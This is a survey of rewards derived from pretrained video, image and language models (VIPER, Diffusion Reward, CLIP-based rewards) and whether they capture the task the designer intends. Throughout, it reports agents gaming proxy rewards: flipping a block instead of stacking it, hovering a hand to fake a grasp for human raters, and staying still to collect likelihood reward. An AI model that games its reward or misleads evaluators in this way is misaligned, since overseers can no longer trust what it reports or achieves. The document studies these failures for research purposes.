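# Reward functions derived from pretrained generative models, and whether they capture the intended task

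## Rewards, proxies and pretrained generative models

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that a rule assigns to its behaviour. Designers have mostly written this rule by hand, and have often found that it did not quite capture what they wanted. In the 2020s, researchers began to derive the reward from large models already trained on text, images or video, much of it from the internet. For example, the reward can be based on the probability a video model assigns to a recording of the agent, or on a language model's answer to whether the task is done. These models contain a good deal of information about how people carry out tasks and talk about them. Researchers disagree over whether such a reward measures the task the designer intended or only the things that tend to accompany that task in the training data.

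### A robot and a kitchen table

Take a robot with one arm, a cloth and a camera, whose owner wants it to wipe the kitchen table after dinner. At each moment the kitchen is in some state s, of which the camera shows a part, and the robot chooses an action a, such as moving the cloth ten centimetres to the left. Its policy, π(a|s), is the rule for choosing: a probability for every action in every state. After each action the reward function R returns a number. The sum of these numbers over a run is the return, and training tries to raise its average:

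J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ·R(s₁,a₁) + γ²·R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The robot tries something, the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The goal of a clean table affects this loop only through the reward function R. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the environment fixes the states, the actions and the physics, while the task designer has to create the reward.

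Suppose the designer rewards the robot for every crumb-coloured pixel that disappears from the camera's picture of the table. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the usual names for three things that can differ here. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which may never have been written down: crumbs in the bin, no sticky patches, no broken glasses, and a floor no dirtier than before. The design specification is what the designer built in, here the pixel count. The revealed specification is what the trained robot does, which might be to push the crumbs onto the floor or lay a placemat over them. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, credit this vocabulary to a 2018 post by Ortega and Maini. The ideal specification is the intended task, and the reward function is the main part of the design specification.

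A bad result does not prove that the reward was bad, because training may have failed to find a good policy. The agent may also show what DeepMind (2022) calls goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct specification keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need a ground-truth reward, an independent measure of the intended task that they can check the other reward against. For the table, it might be the weight of the crumbs in the bin plus a swab of the surface.

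### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The pixel count is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the intended task that agrees with it only in some situations. Fewer visible crumbs mean a cleaner table when the robot wipes in an ordinary way, but not when the placemat is down. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does not do the intended task, and a high reward for such a failed attempt is a false positive.

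*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case from a Lego-stacking experiment. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

Two formal definitions, one more demanding than the other, make the idea more exact. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank at least two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner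 would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's possible choices of rooms. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies that choose at random between actions are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. They concede that the definition is conservative, since a single reversal makes a pair hackable even if training would never run into it.

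*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose one in practice. A designer pictures some ordinary range of behaviour, a base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the goal across that range. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. In its traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. The definition of a proxy doesn't limit how far the two rewards may differ over behaviour the base policy never shows.

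### Probabilities, and what a penalty on change does

A pretrained generative model has been trained on a large body of text, images or video to predict or produce more of the same. For text, Kenton and colleagues describe splitting a sentence so that the last word is the answer the model has to predict and everything before it is the input. No human labels the examples. The trained model gives a probability distribution over possible continuations, and multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of any whole text. Video models do the same with frames, or with compressed codes for frames.

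These products become very small. A hundred words with probability 0.1 each have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Practitioners therefore use the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum (about −230 here, using natural logarithms). The log-probability is zero for a certain outcome and falls as the outcome becomes less probable.

Two more quantities build on it. Entropy is the average of minus the log-probability over everything a distribution might produce, and it measures spread. A robot that picks evenly among eight routines has an entropy of log 8, about 2.08, and one that always runs the same routine has an entropy of zero. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

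KL(π, π₀) = E[ log π(x) − log π₀(x) ], with x drawn from π

The divergence is zero when π and π₀ are identical, and it grows without limit as π puts weight on outcomes that are nearly impossible under π₀. If π₀ is the agent's initial policy, before training on the reward, the divergence measures optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has moved the policy in pursuit of reward.

Developers of language models commonly subtract this divergence from the reward during training, so the quantity they maximise is E[r(x)] − λ·KL(π, π₀). The number λ, called the temperature, sets the price of moving away. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is there (they write β for λ). Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, so its entropy drops to zero. Researchers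 have seen the milder version of this, repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation, dialogue and several other tasks. With the penalty, the optimum is

π∗(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, π∗(x) ∝ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/λ). The derivation, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives for λ = 1, is short. Substituting the definition of π∗ turns the penalised objective into −λ·KL(π, π∗) + λ·log Z. The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π∗. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

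The table illustrates the formula with a robot that initially wipes properly in 99% of runs and lays down the placemat in 1%. The pixel reward gives 3 for wiping (some smears stay visible) and 5 for the placemat. At λ = 1, the optimal policy uses the placemat in about 7% of runs, at a KL divergence of 0.08 from the initial policy. At λ = 0.25, with the same rewards, it does so in about 97%, at a divergence of 4.3. A behaviour with an initial probability of zero would stay at zero for any λ, however high its reward.

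Here x is a complete output, chosen in one step. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an agent that acts step by step, with x as a whole sequence of states and actions. The policy controls the actions but not how the environment responds, so chance generally limits how closely it can match the target.

Solving this formula for the reward gives r(x) = λ·log(π∗(x)/π₀(x)) plus a constant. Given two models, we can therefore treat the second as the result of training the first on some reward, and compute what that reward would have been.

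### Ways to get a reward from a pretrained model

- A likelihood reward is the log-probability a generative model gives to what the agent brings about, as in VIPER, the method of *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which scores the agent with a model trained on videos of experts.
- A similarity reward is the closeness, in a model's internal representation, of the agent's observations to a described or generated goal, for example the match that the image-text model CLIP finds between a camera picture and a sentence, a method that *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reviews.
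- A model judge gives a verdict on whether, or how well, the agent did the task, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges that write out a critique along with it.
- A log-ratio or confidence reward uses a language model's probabilities in place of its stated opinion: either the log-ratio of two models just derived, or, as in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the probability one model gives to particular words in an answer.
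- A language model can write the reward function as program code, and in the system Eureka, which *RDA* (2026) summarises, it also revises the code after seeing how policies trained on earlier versions fared.
- Developers can fine-tune a pretrained model into a reward model, one whose output is the reward itself, often by training it on judgements of which of two attempts is better.

CLIP is not a generative model, because it cannot produce an image or assign one a probability. Its developers trained it contrastively, pulling the representations of an image and its own caption together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the result as learned image-text correspondence. CLIP belongs here because designers use it in the same way as the generative models. They take a model trained on internet data, show it what the agent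 did, and train the agent on the score it returns.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a comparison of four approaches: reward models trained on an AI's preferences, rewards based on similarity, rewards written as code, and asking a language model directly for rewards or actions. The trained reward models performed best, but they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

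### Does the specification problem go away?

The case for doubting that it does runs as follows.

1. A reward taken from a pretrained model depends on the model's training data, on the prompt, and on the rule for reading out a score.
2. The data record what is common or what people describe, which is not always what the designer wants.
3. Training moves the policy towards the places where the two differ.
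4. So the designer's specification problem moves into the data and the prompt, and does not disappear.

Few would deny that these rewards depend on the data, prompt and read-out, but it is unclear how much harm this does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on an AI judge's scores optimizes for one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, credit these models with "a remarkable ability to interpret human intent". If they are right, any sensible prompt might give much the same reward.

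What is common in training data can differ from what people want. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of its past hires. The tool learned to prefer applicants who resembled them, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Robots have a similar difficulty with things that recordings do not show. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot told to wash a cup can complete the washing motions successfully, which does not establish that the cup is clean. However, internet data also contain requests, complaints and reviews, so a model may well have learned to distinguish what people want from what they usually do.

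Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good training algorithm may discover an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation takes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, which is a form of distribution shift (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use). The best reply to these concerns comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who prove that a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a proxy better correlated with the true reward needs a smaller penalty. Their guarantee applies to a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, measured over the states and actions the agent visits, rather than the KL penalty that developers normally use. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), however,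 relays a finding that the KL penalty increased proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not increase true reward.

A different kind of objection to this conclusion is that moving a problem can make it smaller. Krakovna and colleagues say that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it in advance. For example, the question "is the table clean?" covers sticky patches that no pixel rule includes. But judgments can also be wrong. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues cite, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp.

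## Using the probability of a video as the reward

A video model trained on recordings of people wiping tables well should assign a higher probability to video of a robot wiping well than to video of a robot wiping badly. The best-known likelihood reward based on this idea is VIPER, which Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues presented in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody has to label the training videos with the expert's actions or with how well each moment went, so the paper presents VIPER as a way to learn from the large stock of video on the internet. The experiments used a much narrower set of videos, recorded from experts in the same simulators where the agents later trained.

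### How VIPER computes the reward

1. The experimenters collect videos of an expert doing the task.
2. They train a compression network, called a VQ-GAN, that turns each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into a grid of codes from a codebook of 1,024 entries. The grid is 8 by 8 for plain scenes and 16 by 16 for more detailed ones.
3. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each code from the codes that come before it in the same frame and in earlier frames.
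4. They freeze the transformer and start reinforcement learning. After every action, they compress the agent's new camera frame in the same way and pay the reward

r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ)

Here x is a frame and k sets how many earlier frames the model conditions on. Strictly, p is the probability of the frame's codes. Computing the probability of its pixels would require summing over every combination of codes that could represent the frame, and there are far too many combinations.

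A frame of a plain scene has 64 codes. If the model assigns equal probability to all 1,024 possible codes, the reward is 64 × ln(1/1024), or about −444. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to each code that appears, the reward is about −6.7. The reward is at most zero and has no lower limit.

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) works out the effect of this lopsided range in a related case, where the reward is the log-probability a model gives to the agent's action. With four possible actions and the log-probability of a random guess subtracted, an action with probability 0.999 earns about +1.4 and one with probability 0.001 earns about −5.5, so a few improbable events can outweigh many good steps.

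### The most probable video is not a typical one

The undiscounted sum of VIPER's rewards over a run equals the log-probability of the whole video. An agent trained only on these rewards will look for the most probable video, but expert videos don't usually look like that. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, with a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.6 = −510.8. Any one sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 = −673.0, so it is about 10⁷⁰ times less probable.

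Yet nobody who flips this coin 1,000 times will ever see all heads, because the probability is about 10⁻²²². Only one sequence is all heads, while about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads, and roughly 95% of attempts give between 570 and 630 heads. An agent that could choose how each flip lands, with ln p as its reward, would choose heads all 1,000 times.

The same thing can happen with a cloth on a table. Suppose that in the expert videos the cloth stays still in 20% of time steps and moves in each of eight directions in 10%. The robot then receives a reward of ln 0.2 = −1.6 for each step in which the cloth stays still, and ln 0.1 = −2.3 for each step in which it moves. The expert moves the cloth 80% of the time, but the robot gets the most reward by never moving it, because the probability of movement is split among eight directions. Similarly, Escontrela and colleagues cite a finding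 that the most likely image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background, although the training data contain no empty images.

### Matching the videos by adding entropy

VIPER's answer is to change the objective, so that the agent matches the whole range of expert videos and does not look for the most probable one. Let q be the distribution of videos that the agent produces and p the distribution of the video model. The KL divergence between them is

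KL(q, p) = E[ ln q(x) − ln p(x) ] = −E[ ln p(x) ] − H(q), with x drawn from q

where H(q) is the entropy of the agent's videos. Both log-probabilities split into a sum over frames, so minimising the divergence means maximising

Σₜ ( E[ ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ] + H( q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) ) )

The log-probability in this sum is VIPER's reward, and the entropy term rewards variety. In the coin example, laying down 1,000 heads every time scores −510.8 and has zero entropy, so its total is −510.8. Actually flipping the coin scores −673.0 on average but has an entropy of 673.0, so its total is zero. No strategy can have a higher total, because a KL divergence is never negative.

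This is also a special case of the KL-penalised objective used for language models. If the temperature is 1, the initial policy π₀ is uniform, and r = ln p, then the formula π∗ ∝ π₀·exp(r) gives π∗ = p.

An agent can't easily compute the entropy of its own videos, so VIPER replaces it with an exploration bonus, giving the reward ln p + β·r_expl, where β scales the bonus. One option for the bonus, Plan2Explore, trains an ensemble of ten models to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for going where their predictions differ. Another, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has seen before.

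These bonuses are only a loose substitute for the entropy term, because they reward novelty and fade as the agent's surroundings become familiar, whereas that term would keep rewarding variety indefinitely. The proof that the best agent reproduces the expert videos holds for the KL objective, but only roughly for the reward VIPER uses in training.

Even a perfect match would only make the agent as good as the experts. If a third of the people in the videos leave the corners of the table sticky, the robot would do so a third of the time. The reward measures similarity to the videos, so it captures the intended task to the extent that the videos show someone doing it.

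### What VIPER achieved

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 tasks: seven Atari games, six simulated robot-arm tasks from RLBench, and 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, swing or run. The agents received only pixels and never the task's own reward, which the researchers used as the ground truth for measuring performance.

They compared VIPER with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a form of adversarial imitation. AMP trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. They also trained "task oracles", agents that did receive the task reward.

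VIPER came close to the oracle and beat AMP on both the Control Suite and Atari. On RLBench it did better than the oracle. RLBench gives a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, so an agent that never completes one by luck has nothing to learn from, while VIPER gives one at every step. The result therefore doesn't mean that the video model measures success better than RLBench does.

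AMP did much worse with expert videos for all tasks than with videos for one task only. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have classified every frame of the current task as fake, leaving the agent without a useful signal. They stopped the AMP runs on the Control Suite early because of poor performance, so the comparison there does not cover the full length of training. However, in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two other adversarial methods on a strong learning algorithm and also found them weak and unstable. Their method, XIPER, is a successor to VIPER that first redraws the agent's camera image to look like the expert's.

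Both teams also found that the likelihood reward correlates with the ground-truth reward. But they tested this on recordings of experts and of agents acting at random, which almost any sensible measure would separate. Reward hacking occurs in behaviour that is neither expert nor random, such as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Without the exploration bonus, VIPER's agents behaved poorly on the Control Suite, as the coin example suggests they would. Yang and colleagues found that removing the bonus from XIPER improved results on some tasks but badly damaged them on others, such as making a simulated cheetah run. One possible reason for the difference is that in a task like balancing a pole, a good expert keeps almost everything still, so the most probable video is a good one.

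The reward also depends on which details the compression preserves. In the Atari game Breakout, the player has to keep a ball in the air, and Escontrela and colleagues report that the model failed to represent the ball when there were too few codes per frame. A reward computed from those codes can't reflect the ball's position, however good the transformer is.

### Why a likelihood reward favours stillness

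When Escontrela and colleagues first trained on RLBench videos at the full frame rate, the model assigned high likelihoods to videos in which the arm did not move, and the resulting policies rarely moved the arm. They tentatively suggest that this happened because the simulator issues commands very frequently and the arms in the demonstrations accelerate slowly at the start, so adjacent frames are nearly identical. A model can then predict well by copying the last frame, and an agent can match that prediction by keeping the arm still. To address this, they kept only every fourth frame, both in training and when computing the reward.

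Agents also often settled into a fixed pose that earned a high reward when Escontrela and colleagues replaced the transformer with a model that predicts the next frame and compares the prediction with the real frame in an internal representation. They expect the same on many tasks if the model is not given past frames, because the reward is then just the probability of each frame by itself, and the agent can find a probable frame and hold it.

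Conditioning the model on more past frames improved results, up to a point. With more frames, the model can assign a low probability to a cloth staying still for ten frames, provided the expert never paused for that long.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, tested VIPER's reward on altered versions of 16 expert episodes from each of two collections of robot videos. When they duplicated frames, which interrupts progress on the task without changing any individual image, the reward rose by 7.0% in one collection and 5.3% in the other. When they cut the videos into chunks and shuffled them, it fell by 6.0% and 11.8%. The likelihood reward therefore depends on whether events come in a plausible order, but it can rise when nothing is happening.

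Part of the cause may be how video models are trained. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that a video model trained on next-token likelihood often repeated itself when predicting several steps ahead. Further training directly on measures of video quality reduced the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. This result concerns generated videos, and no agent was trained on the model's probabilities. But a model that generates repeated frames too often presumably assigns them too much probability, so a likelihood reward would give an agent too much reward for them.

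Escontrela and colleagues warn that if the environment is random, or the demonstrator's behaviour is noisy, the agent may come to prefer states in which the video model is least uncertain. Still scenes are one example of such predictable states. Suppose a curtain flaps in the wind behind one half of the kitchen table. No model can predict how the curtain will move, so even a flawless wipe on that side earns a low reward, and the robot collects more by wiping the other half twice.

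The exact KL objective would avoid this problem, because its entropy term counts the curtain's movement as part of the agent's variety, which cancels the loss in log-probability. To be practical, VIPER replaces the entropy term with a bonus based on disagreement between predictors. This bonus doesn't cancel the loss, because with enough experience the predictors all make the same forecast for the curtain and the bonus there disappears.

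Several groups have since proposed rewards that don't simply read out how predictable the agent's video is:

- Li and colleagues pay for change in their method, DiTaR. It computes a score φ between 0 and 1 for how well recent frames fit the learned course of the task, and the reward is the current φ minus its value four steps earlier. An agent whose score has stopped changing earns nothing from it. Duplicating frames lowered this reward by 21.1% and 26.4% in the two collections.
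- *Dream2Reward* (2026) has a generative model predict what a successful change would look like, and compares the change that took place with this prediction.
- *SPAR* (2026), which grades generated videos, repeats single frames to make still clips and subtracts the prediction error of the real video from that of the clips. This corrects for scenes that are easy to predict because of how they look. A completely frozen video would score about zero, so the correction discourages stillness only if good moving videos score above zero.

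### Diffusion Reward: paying for a confident prediction

In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reported another problem with VIPER. Its reward was sharply lower for new videos than for the expert videos used in training, even when the new ones showed equally good behaviour. They proposed a reward that doesn't score the observed frame.

Their starting point was an observation about video models. They let a model continue a video several times from the same past frames and compared the continuations with one another. After frames from an expert the continuations were much alike, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. After frames from random behaviour the figure was 0.83. The reward is therefore the negative of the conditional entropy, meaning the entropy of the model's prediction given the past frames z:

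r = −H( p(· | z) ) = E[ ln p(x | z) ], with x drawn from p

In VIPER, x is the frame that followed the agent's action. In this formula, the model generates x, and the agent affects the reward only through z, the two frames the agent has already produced. An unusual frame lowers the reward only if the model predicts a wide spread of possible continuations after it.

The model is a diffusion model, which generates a frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps. It has no explicit formula for the probability of the result, so Huang and colleagues have to estimate the entropy. They compress the frames into codes, as VIPER does. To compute a reward, they start from random codes and remove the noise in ten steps. They compare the probability of this whole chain under the model with its probability under the reverse process, which adds noise by a fixed rule. The logarithm of the ratio is,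 on average, a lower bound on ln p for the generated frame.

In principle, one would repeat this many times and take the mean. Huang and colleagues do it only once per step for speed, then rescale the result using its mean and spread on the expert videos.

The single sample makes the reward noisy, and this noise turned out to be useful. When Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from the generation process, the agents learned less well. When they used four samples instead of one, learning stalled temporarily midway through training, although the final performance was satisfactory. They think the randomness helps the agent explore. If so, some of the benefit of Diffusion Reward doesn't come from what the video model learned about the task.

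The complete reward has three components:

r = (1 − α)·r_entropy + α·r_RND + r_task

The term r_task is the simulator's own reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In nine of the ten tasks, α was 0.95, which gave most of the weight to the RND exploration bonus. In the tenth task, a robot hand has to turn a pen, and the bonus could lead the hand to drop it, so the researchers set α to zero.

Seven of the ten tasks came from the benchmark MetaWorld and used a gripper, and the other three came from the benchmark Adroit and used a many-jointed hand. Diffusion Reward outperformed the best competing method by 38% on MetaWorld and 35% on Adroit. All the methods received the task reward, which generally helped them.

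In this comparison, VIPER did worse than AMP and worse than RND with no learned reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the widely varying scale of log-probabilities, which may have outweighed the exploration bonus. Rescaling VIPER's reward helped but did not close the gap. They also tested both rewards with both kinds of video model, and the entropy reward did better than the likelihood reward with each.

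It is less clear that the entropy reward avoids the preference for predictability, since low entropy means that the continuation is predictable. When Li and colleagues duplicated frames, Diffusion Reward rose by 0.9% in one collection and 6.8% in the other. In the second collection, it also rose by about 7% when they looped a segment of the video or made it drift backwards.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that their reward fell in the final stage of two door-opening tasks, even though that is when the agent completes the task. They put this down to the difficulty of modelling how a door moves.

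### Where the intended task comes in

VIPER's agents never received the task reward, but that reward had shaped the expert behaviour that the video model learned to predict. For the Control Suite and Atari, Escontrela and colleagues made the expert videos by training other agents on the ground-truth reward until they stopped improving, recording 1,000 episodes and keeping the top 50 or 100. For RLBench, they instead used a motion planner with full access to the simulation's state. Yang and colleagues also took their expert videos from agents already trained with reinforcement learning.

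These experiments show that an agent can learn a task from videos of another agent, even when the videos come without actions or scores. They don't show that a model trained on general footage contains a usable measure of what a designer wants. Escontrela and colleagues list the dependence on expert videos from the same environment as a limitation, and say that such data are not readily available in the real world.

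One can reply that the circle exists only in simulators. The owner of a kitchen has no formula for a clean table but can easily film herself wiping one, and the video then supplies the specification. I think this is the strongest case for the method, but

 the evidence from real robots is thin. Huang and colleagues recorded people operating a robot hand that picks up a bowl, ten successful attempts and ten random ones, and their reward was higher for the successful ones. They also trained a real arm to press a button from recorded data, and Diffusion Reward did clearly better than VIPER. Both tests involve a single short task.

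Diffusion Reward also specifies the intended task through r_task, the simulator's success signal. Huang and colleagues removed this term on two of the Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and found that performance fell dramatically overall. It fell less on the door task, perhaps because an agent seeking novelty will eventually open the door. They conclude that complex manipulation needs a signal of task completion. These results suggest that the video model helps the agent reach the goal, but that a separate signal is needed to check whether it has done so.

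Li and colleagues tested how much a learned reward adds when the environment already reports success, using 12 MetaWorld tasks and four from another benchmark, ManiSkill. All agents had the same learning algorithm, RND bonus and success signal, and differed only in the learned reward. They also used each reward to train policies for three tasks on a real arm from 150 recorded demonstrations, with ten trials per task. ReWiND, in the table below, is a model trained to estimate how far a task has progressed.

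| Learned reward | MetaWorld success | ManiSkill success | Real arm success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Agents did worse with VIPER's reward or Diffusion Reward added than with no learned reward. A success signal can't correct a misleading reward if the agent never succeeds, and an agent that gets reward for likelihood by hardly moving may never succeed.

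This contradicts Huang and colleagues, who found that Diffusion Reward clearly improved on the success signal and RND together. Li and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and for each task they kept the weights of the learned reward and the bonus fixed across methods. This may have put Diffusion Reward at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues had found that it works well only when the bonus has a weight of around 0.95. The tasks also differed between the two papers. Still, a reward that captured the intended task should not need such careful balancing against a novelty bonus.

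DiTaR did best in all three settings, but it also had much broader training data. Most of that data came from large collections of real robot videos, while its competitors learned from expert videos of the tasks themselves. In the simulated tasks, DiTaR also relied on the success signal, and Li and colleagues leave learning from video alone to future work.

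## Rewarding images that match a described goal

VIPER and Diffusion Reward need recordings of somebody doing the task, but a designer can specify a similarity reward with a written description of the goal. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, has one network for images and one for text. Both networks turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. A designer can therefore write "a clean kitchen table" and give the robot more reward the closer the camera image's vector is to the description's vector.

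### The cosine between a picture and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this idea VLM-RM. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in both images and text, and "zero-shot" means that nobody trains it further for the task. The reward takes three steps:

1. CLIP's text network turns the task description into a vector g. This happens only once.
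2. For each state the agent reaches, the simulator draws a picture, and CLIP's image network turns it into a vector s.
3. The program scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, R = s · g, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The vector s also reflects things like the lighting and the colour of the floor, which can raise or lower the cosine. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore offer an optional correction. The designer writes a second, "baseline" sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" to go with "a humanoid robot kneeling". If b is the vector of the baseline sentence, the corrected reward is

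R = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

Here proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 the reward depends only on where proj(s) falls on that line.

For example, suppose each vector has only three numbers (CLIP's have hundreds), for kneeling, the presence of a robot, and an odd background. Let b = (0, 1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A robot standing in front of a plain background has s = (0, 1, 0), and a robot kneeling in front of an odd background has s = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). Both have a cosine of 0.80 with g, so the plain reward gives them the same score. At α = 1, the standing robot still gets 0.80, but the kneeling robot gets 0.998.

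The correction also discards things the designer cares about if the two sentences don't distinguish them. With "a kitchen table" as the baseline and "a clean kitchen table" as the goal, a broken glass on the floor may stop affecting the reward, as may the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the line may miss relevant information, and treat α as a setting to tune. In their tests on kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially for small models. On three poses that agents had failed to learn reliably without it, an α of 0.2 made little difference and larger values made the agents perform worse.

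### What "a humanoid robot kneeling" leaves open

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described by the first sentence the researchers tried, with α = 0. The simulator has no ground-truth reward for most of these poses, so one author rated 100 runs per pose, using the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. A run was a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

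| Sentence given to CLIP | What the rater required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees on the floor, in balance, not in mid-air | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | Arms crossed, not just hands touching | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | Only one foot on the floor, in balance | 0% |

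The other four poses (standing up, raising both arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position) all had success rates of 100%.

The intended task includes all the rater's requirements, but the sentences describing the goals leave most of them out. A robot on one knee is also kneeling, and the sentence doesn't specify how the robot should get down or which way it should face. The reward fills these gaps based on the captioned pictures CLIP learned from. For kneeling, the robot did what the rater wanted, which supports the view that a pretrained model can supply details the designer leaves out.

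However, this reward scores one picture at a time, so it can't measure how the robot moves. A robot that throws itself to the floor reaches the pose sooner than one that lowers itself gently, so it collects more reward. A kitchen table with a placemat over the crumbs may also earn a high reward for matching "a clean kitchen table".

The two tasks with 0% success probably failed for different reasons. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot can't stand on one leg because its simulated feet are round, in which case the reward may not be at fault. They also suspect that CLIP can't distinguish standing with crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, the agent scored well without crossing its arms.

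They also compared four CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task. Agents trained with the largest model had a success rate of 100%, and those trained with any of the other three had a success rate of zero. The reward itself, however, improved gradually with size. The researchers measured this with the EPIC distance, which here is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the reward and a person's labels of which pictures show the goal. The distance fell roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, but they found it hard to predict at what point an agent would learn the task. All the labelled pictures came from a training run with the largest model, which is a limitation because an agent trained with a smaller model might seek out other states, where that model's reward could be worse.

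The appearance of the simulation also affected the success rate. For kneeling, the rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera was moved as well.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect better models to fix most of the failures they saw. They also expect some misspecification to remain when a sentence contains too little information about what the person wants, and they recommend independent monitoring of agents trained this way. They leave the reward's robustness to optimisation pressure for future work.

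### Using a video as the goal

A single image often can't show whether a robot did things in the right order. RoboCLIP, which Sontakke and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores a video of the whole episode. A pretrained video-and-text model turns the video into a vector, and the agent receives one reward at the end of the episode, based on how similar that video's vector is to the vector of a text description or a demonstration.

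A demonstration shows many details that a sentence leaves out, such as where the crumbs should go. But it also includes details that don't matter, such as the direction of wiping, and a single recording doesn't show which details are part of the task.

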